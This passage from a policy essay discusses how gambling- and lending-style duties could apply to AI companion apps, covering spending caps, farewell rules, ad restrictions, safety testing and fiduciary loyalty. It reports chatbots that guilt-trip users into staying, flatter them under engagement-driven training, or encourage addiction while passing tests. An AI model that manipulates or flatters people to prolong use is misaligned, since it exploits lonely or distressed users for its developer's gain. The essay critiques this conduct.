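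| Named executive | Test results, complaints and staff warnings | Approve or stop each launch and record the reasons | Senior staff time and personal risk | The role becomes a formality or a scapegoat |

Of the duties placed on gambling companies, the check on heavy use transfers least well to AI providers. Gambling companies can count deposits, but people may chat with an AI for hours because they are lonely, programming for work or working on a long story. The average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, according to *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a discussion paper for the European Policy Centre (Goutbeek, 2026). A two-hour threshold would therefore catch many fairly ordinary users of that app.

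Spending is a better signal on a companion app. Martin, the invented widower, spends €300 a month on his, but the company doesn't know whether he can afford it. Searching public records for his debts, as a gambling company would, might show whether he can, but not whether he has stopped seeing his friends. The company would do better to show him his total spending and let him set a limit that takes a day or two to raise. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) recommends that regulators require such "pre-commitment tools", as well as registers that let people exclude themselves. A register is simple enough for companion apps, but someone who barred himself from every chatbot might lose a tool he needs for work.

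A limit is also likely to work better than a warning. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) points out that usage warnings assume people are rational and will stop once informed, while companion apps adapt emotionally to keep them engaged. A limit lets Martin decide in the morning how much he can spend at midnight.

The ban on inducements is easier to enforce because a goodbye is easy to recognize. An app can give everyone a plain farewell without knowing who is lonely, and outsiders can test it as De Freitas and colleagues did. Follow-up questions are harder to regulate because some are useful, such as an offer to help find a doctor, while others, such as an offer of another personality quiz, may only prolong the chat. Goutbeek cites a finding that GPT-5 suggested a follow-up in 99% of cases when users reported mental distress. A rule could ban specific tactics, such as claiming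 that the companion will suffer or holding back a promised secret, and still allow ordinary questions.

Free message limits pose a related problem. If someone reaches the limit while writing about suicide, the app may offer an upgrade when they feel least able to refuse. The company should let the conversation continue for free. Some people might feign distress to get free messages, but those messages would use only some extra computing power.

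A wall between distress data and advertising would let a company use a distress flag to turn ads off but never to choose them. Britain's gambling rules will impose a similar restriction on credit data. In the United States, the People-First Chatbot Bill, described by the privacy group EPIC (2026), would restrict the use of chat logs to target ads at users of any age. But an ad system that learns from sales could still find distressed people without the flag, so a regulator should test which ads reach them as well as check who can access the distress data.

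Even an inaccurate detector of users in crisis can be useful if a company analyzes test results separately for the people it flags. Suppose a company tests a clingier companion on half of its million users. The change raises use by 50% among the 0.15% of people who are in crisis and has no effect on anyone else. If everyone used the app equally before, average use rises by only 0.075%, which random differences between the two halves would hide.

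Among flagged users, however, about one in eight is in crisis, so their average use rises by 6%. If the standard deviation of individual use is about equal to the average, then with about 5,700 flagged users in each half of the test, chance would typically produce a gap of around 2% between the halves, and a 6% rise would stand out. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to reveal a harmful product change even if it is too unreliable to justify closing anyone's account. Use may vary more than this, in which case the company would need a larger or longer test.

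These results must be compatible with the wall, so a separate safety team could hold the flags and tell the growth team only how the flagged users fared as a group. The safety team would also need to measure more than time spent talking, since a longer conversation with someone in crisis may be a good one. A survey a few weeks later would better reflect users' considered judgment.

Limits on the product don't require detecting who is vulnerable, and their closest equivalent in lending, the price cap, had the best record of the rules tried there. If a regulator capped spending on companion extras at €50 a month, Martin would save €250, and the company would have much less reason to learn what makes him spend. It might respond by raising the subscription price, as payday lenders responded by moving to installment loans, but that would at least spread the cost across all its users. A limit on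 adults' hours seems harder to defend, because it would also cut off a housebound person who is happy chatting all day.

Some limits could apply only to riskier products. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, found that signs resembling behavioral addiction differed with the role a companion played. It suggests stricter requirements for high-risk roles, such as romantic partners. However, people who post about their companions may not be typical users. A company could also easily avoid the stricter requirements by relabeling a romantic partner as a study buddy.

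Requiring companies to name an executive responsible for each launch would make it harder for them to treat a bad one as nobody's decision. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT, this person would have had to write down why users' approval outweighed the testers' unease. British gambling companies must already have such an executive for their VIP schemes. The closest existing rule for chatbots seems to be Australia's online safety code, which requires companies to appoint trust and safety staff, handle complaints and report on compliance every year, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues think this gives noncommercial concerns a formal place in the company, though they warn that compliance could become box-ticking. One of them has an honorary advisory role with the regulator that enforces the code.

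### What companies promise, and what others propose

Besides limiting ads, companies have voluntarily accepted other parts of these duties. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI committed to adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

The first published scores from these tests show a large improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the versions of GPT-5 from August 15 and October 3, 2025. The emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the mental health score from 0.273 to 0.926, where 1 is best. OpenAI cautions that the error rates are not representative of ordinary traffic and that the tests may change. In August 2025, the company also said that its safeguards can fall short in long conversations, and the people who depend most on a chatbot are likely to have many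 of those.

Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's approach to unhealthy chatbot relationships the most advanced of those they compared, including the laws of New York and California, but note that outsiders can neither enforce it nor see how consistently the company applies it. Companies can also back away from such commitments, as OpenAI did when, within months, it narrowed its promise to keep ads away from health and politics. Goutbeek expects commercial pressure to keep weakening these promises, and cites Anthropic's decision to drop an earlier safety pledge. Goutbeek therefore urges the EU to ban paid influence in chatbots' answers now, while the major companies still say they oppose such influence.

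Goutbeek would go further and bar all advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support. A company could avoid the ban by showing that its product doesn't respond to therapeutic concerns or simulate empathy. The ban would protect people whose distress goes undetected, but hardly any general assistant could meet the condition for avoiding it, so in practice it would end most chatbot advertising in the EU.

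Goutbeek also suggests an independent safety rating, modeled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars. The proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the maker of the Rover 100 stopped producing it after it received one star and demand collapsed. Chatbots would be harder to rate, because their makers change them often and the same chatbot can treat two users differently. The models that Williams and colleagues trained did well on standard tests while encouraging addiction. Testing for a useful rating would have to include long conversations with simulated users in many kinds of trouble.

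Other proposals rely on the courts or cover only children. *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026) describes legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero's plan to treat harmful companion design as a product defect, so that injured users could sue. Lawsuits would work better for severe injuries than for months of lost sleep, for which few people would hire a lawyer. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) calls for companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to children, and Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) includes a model state law on manipulative chatbots that also covers only children. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing the effect of any chatbot law after it passes. Such reviews would be especially valuable because nobody has tried most of these duties on chatbots.

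### A duty of loyalty

Specific rules can only ban tactics that someone has thought of. A broader approach would make AI developers fiduciaries. A fiduciary has power over another person's interests and must put those interests ahead of its own, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers are in a similar position because they control how an assistant behaves, users cannot inspect those choices, and the assistant's attentive manner invites people to rely on it. The same can apply to a general-purpose assistant if someone uses it for months and entrusts it with personal information.

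Lange derives four duties from this relationship. Loyalty forbids a developer to put its interest in engagement ahead of the user's interests. Care requires it to look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice. Candor requires it to disclose important changes and to keep a companion from promising permanence that the developer won't guarantee. Good faith limits the reasons for which the developer may change a product that people rely on.

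A developer bound by a duty of loyalty could breach it without hurting anyone. A trustee who invests a child's money in her own business breaches it even if the business thrives, because she had a personal stake in the decision. For chatbots, this would remove the hardest part of many cases, such as proving that a companion app, rather than grief, had made a bereaved user worse off. A regulator would need to show only that the company's interest in keeping the user had shaped how the app treated them.

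This conflict is clearest when a company shapes its model around retention or revenue. Lange sees no conflict in signals that track real benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for those signals, and relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading but keeps using them because fixing the problem would reduce engagement. On this view, OpenAI's thumbs-up reward began as a mistake, and keeping it to protect return rates would have been disloyal.

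A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If it can't, it must neutralize the conflict so that it no longer affects decisions, and if that fails, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange proposes neutralizing the conflict by separating the teams responsible for retention from those that design training, tests and safeguards. Independent reviewers would examine the training, and the company would record who was responsible for each important decision and why it was made.

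In a companion app, the retention team could still set prices and advertise the product, but it could not choose how the companion says goodbye. The separation could easily become a formality if both teams report to an executive whose bonus depends on daily users. Lange also identifies a deeper difficulty, which is that a chatbot trained to increase engagement has the company's interest built into its answers, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice. If engineers cannot separate that interest from the answers, Lange concludes, the company must stop the conflicted activity. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* takes a similar view of AI agents, arguing that if a company cannot see into its own system well enough to ensure good faith, that is a reason not to deploy it.

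Others propose narrower versions. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would require a chatbot whose owner takes money from payday lenders to say so when someone asks about loans. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, consider disclosure insufficient and would forbid steering users toward a company's partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. Their proposal covers only AI agents that act on a user's behalf, for example by booking a hotel, so it would not cover a companion that only talks. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which has a similar scope, would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026).

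Lawyers disagree about whether such a duty needs new legislation. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that courts can already recognize one based on how a company designs and markets a system and how people rely on it. Marks also argues that the duty would bar companies from exploiting emotional reliance. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would recognize such a duty for AI agents, because users don't control the developer in the way agency law requires. They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since users rarely notice disloyalty and each may lose only a little. Private lawsuits seem even less likely to be enough for companion apps, so a regulator would have to do much of the enforcement.

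The best-known objections come from an earlier debate about social media. Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. They add that a company paid only by advertisers has little reason to put users first. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health and financial companies already manage duties to both shareholders and clients. Chatbot companies also have paying subscribers, which weakens the objection about advertisers, though it remains strong for people on ChatGPT's free plan.

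Khan and Pozen also doubted that Facebook resembled a doctor or lawyer, since it mainly gave people access to a network. Marks accepts that fiduciary duties were a poor fit for this kind of platform, but argues that companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and so build the trust that fiduciary law protects. Supporters hope that fiduciary status would help rules survive free speech challenges like the one to California's engagement clause. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes the argument that the First Amendment allows somewhat more regulation of fiduciaries than of other businesses. Khan and Pozen think this advantage is probably illusory.

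*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) raises the objection that has held up best, which is that treating companies as information fiduciaries could make people complacent and lead them to abandon stronger regulation. A company might well prefer a broad promise of loyalty, which it can interpret for itself, to a cap on spending. Lange shares the concern and proposes the duty as a complement to regulation. Fraser and colleagues, who favor a general duty of care, describe the opposite danger: in Britain, pressure for legal certainty turned a broad duty for online platforms into a list of specific rules. The two approaches work best together, with firm rules against known tactics and a general duty to cover new ones.

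### Privacy, choice and the risk of driving people away

Protecting distressed users could mean watching everyone more closely. Lange acknowledges that a company obliged to look for hidden harm also gains power over its users. This is a good reason to rely first on duties that need no monitoring, such as plain farewells and spending caps. Where monitoring is necessary, companies can delete flags quickly and report on groups instead of individuals. A service that encrypts conversations so that it cannot read them should not have to weaken the encryption. Lange would accept this design if the company chose it to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm.

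Adults may also resent a company that decides what is good for them. Erickson argues that a loyal assistant could warn someone about vaping and still answer their question about vapes. Lange goes further and says that a developer can breach good faith by making an assistant more resistant to its users for their own benefit, even if the developer is right about what benefits them. However, Lange treats a legal requirement to protect users as a legitimate reason for such a change. Legislation would therefore give companies an authority they shouldn't simply assume, and it would let voters debate the rule. Most of the six duties restrict the company rather than the user, so Martin could still talk all night to a companion that is barred from begging him to stay.

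More evidence supports the fear that people will lose help they value. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that when Character.AI restricted teenagers' access, young users filled forums with panic and grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens". It also says that companions can ease isolation among older people and let people with autism or social anxiety practice conversation. Abruptly removing a companion can therefore be harmful in itself. Goutbeek proposes that companies plan for a companion's retirement and let users take their data to another service.

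Goutbeek is less persuasive about people who would lose free access if advertising stopped. Goutbeek argues that chatbot therapy with real medical benefits should go through the health system, and that losing free access to support that doesn't work is no special injustice. But someone who cannot afford a therapist may value a sympathetic listener even if no trial shows a medical benefit. A narrower rule against ads only in flagged conversations would cost the company about 1% of its ad income in the earlier example, which is too little to threaten a free service.

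Nobody seems to have measured whether strict rules would drive people to unregulated apps. It is somewhat reassuring that the regulator found no clear sign that the payday loan cap sent borrowers to loan sharks. The risk also depends on the rule. A strict time limit would give users much more reason to switch apps than a ban on companions pleading with them to stay. Few people would leave over such a ban, since pleading made participants in the farewell study more eager to quit.

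People can also download a model and run it themselves. Australia's code is meant to cover some of these models by requiring the platforms that distribute them to enforce its rules on their customers, but it cannot control what someone does at home with a copy they already have. A model on a person's own computer may still do harm, but its developer earns nothing from longer conversations with it and so has no commercial incentive to prolong them.

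Some duties would be disproportionately expensive for small companies, and separate test results would often be useless to them. In an app with 20,000 users, the detector would flag about 227 people, or roughly 113 in each half of a test. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13% between the halves, which would hide a 6% effect. A regulator could limit the duty to produce separate results to large companies at first, much as Britain's Gambling Commission plans to start its financial risk assessments with large companies. But a plain farewell costs a small company almost nothing to write, and a small app may have attracted its users because they are lonely.
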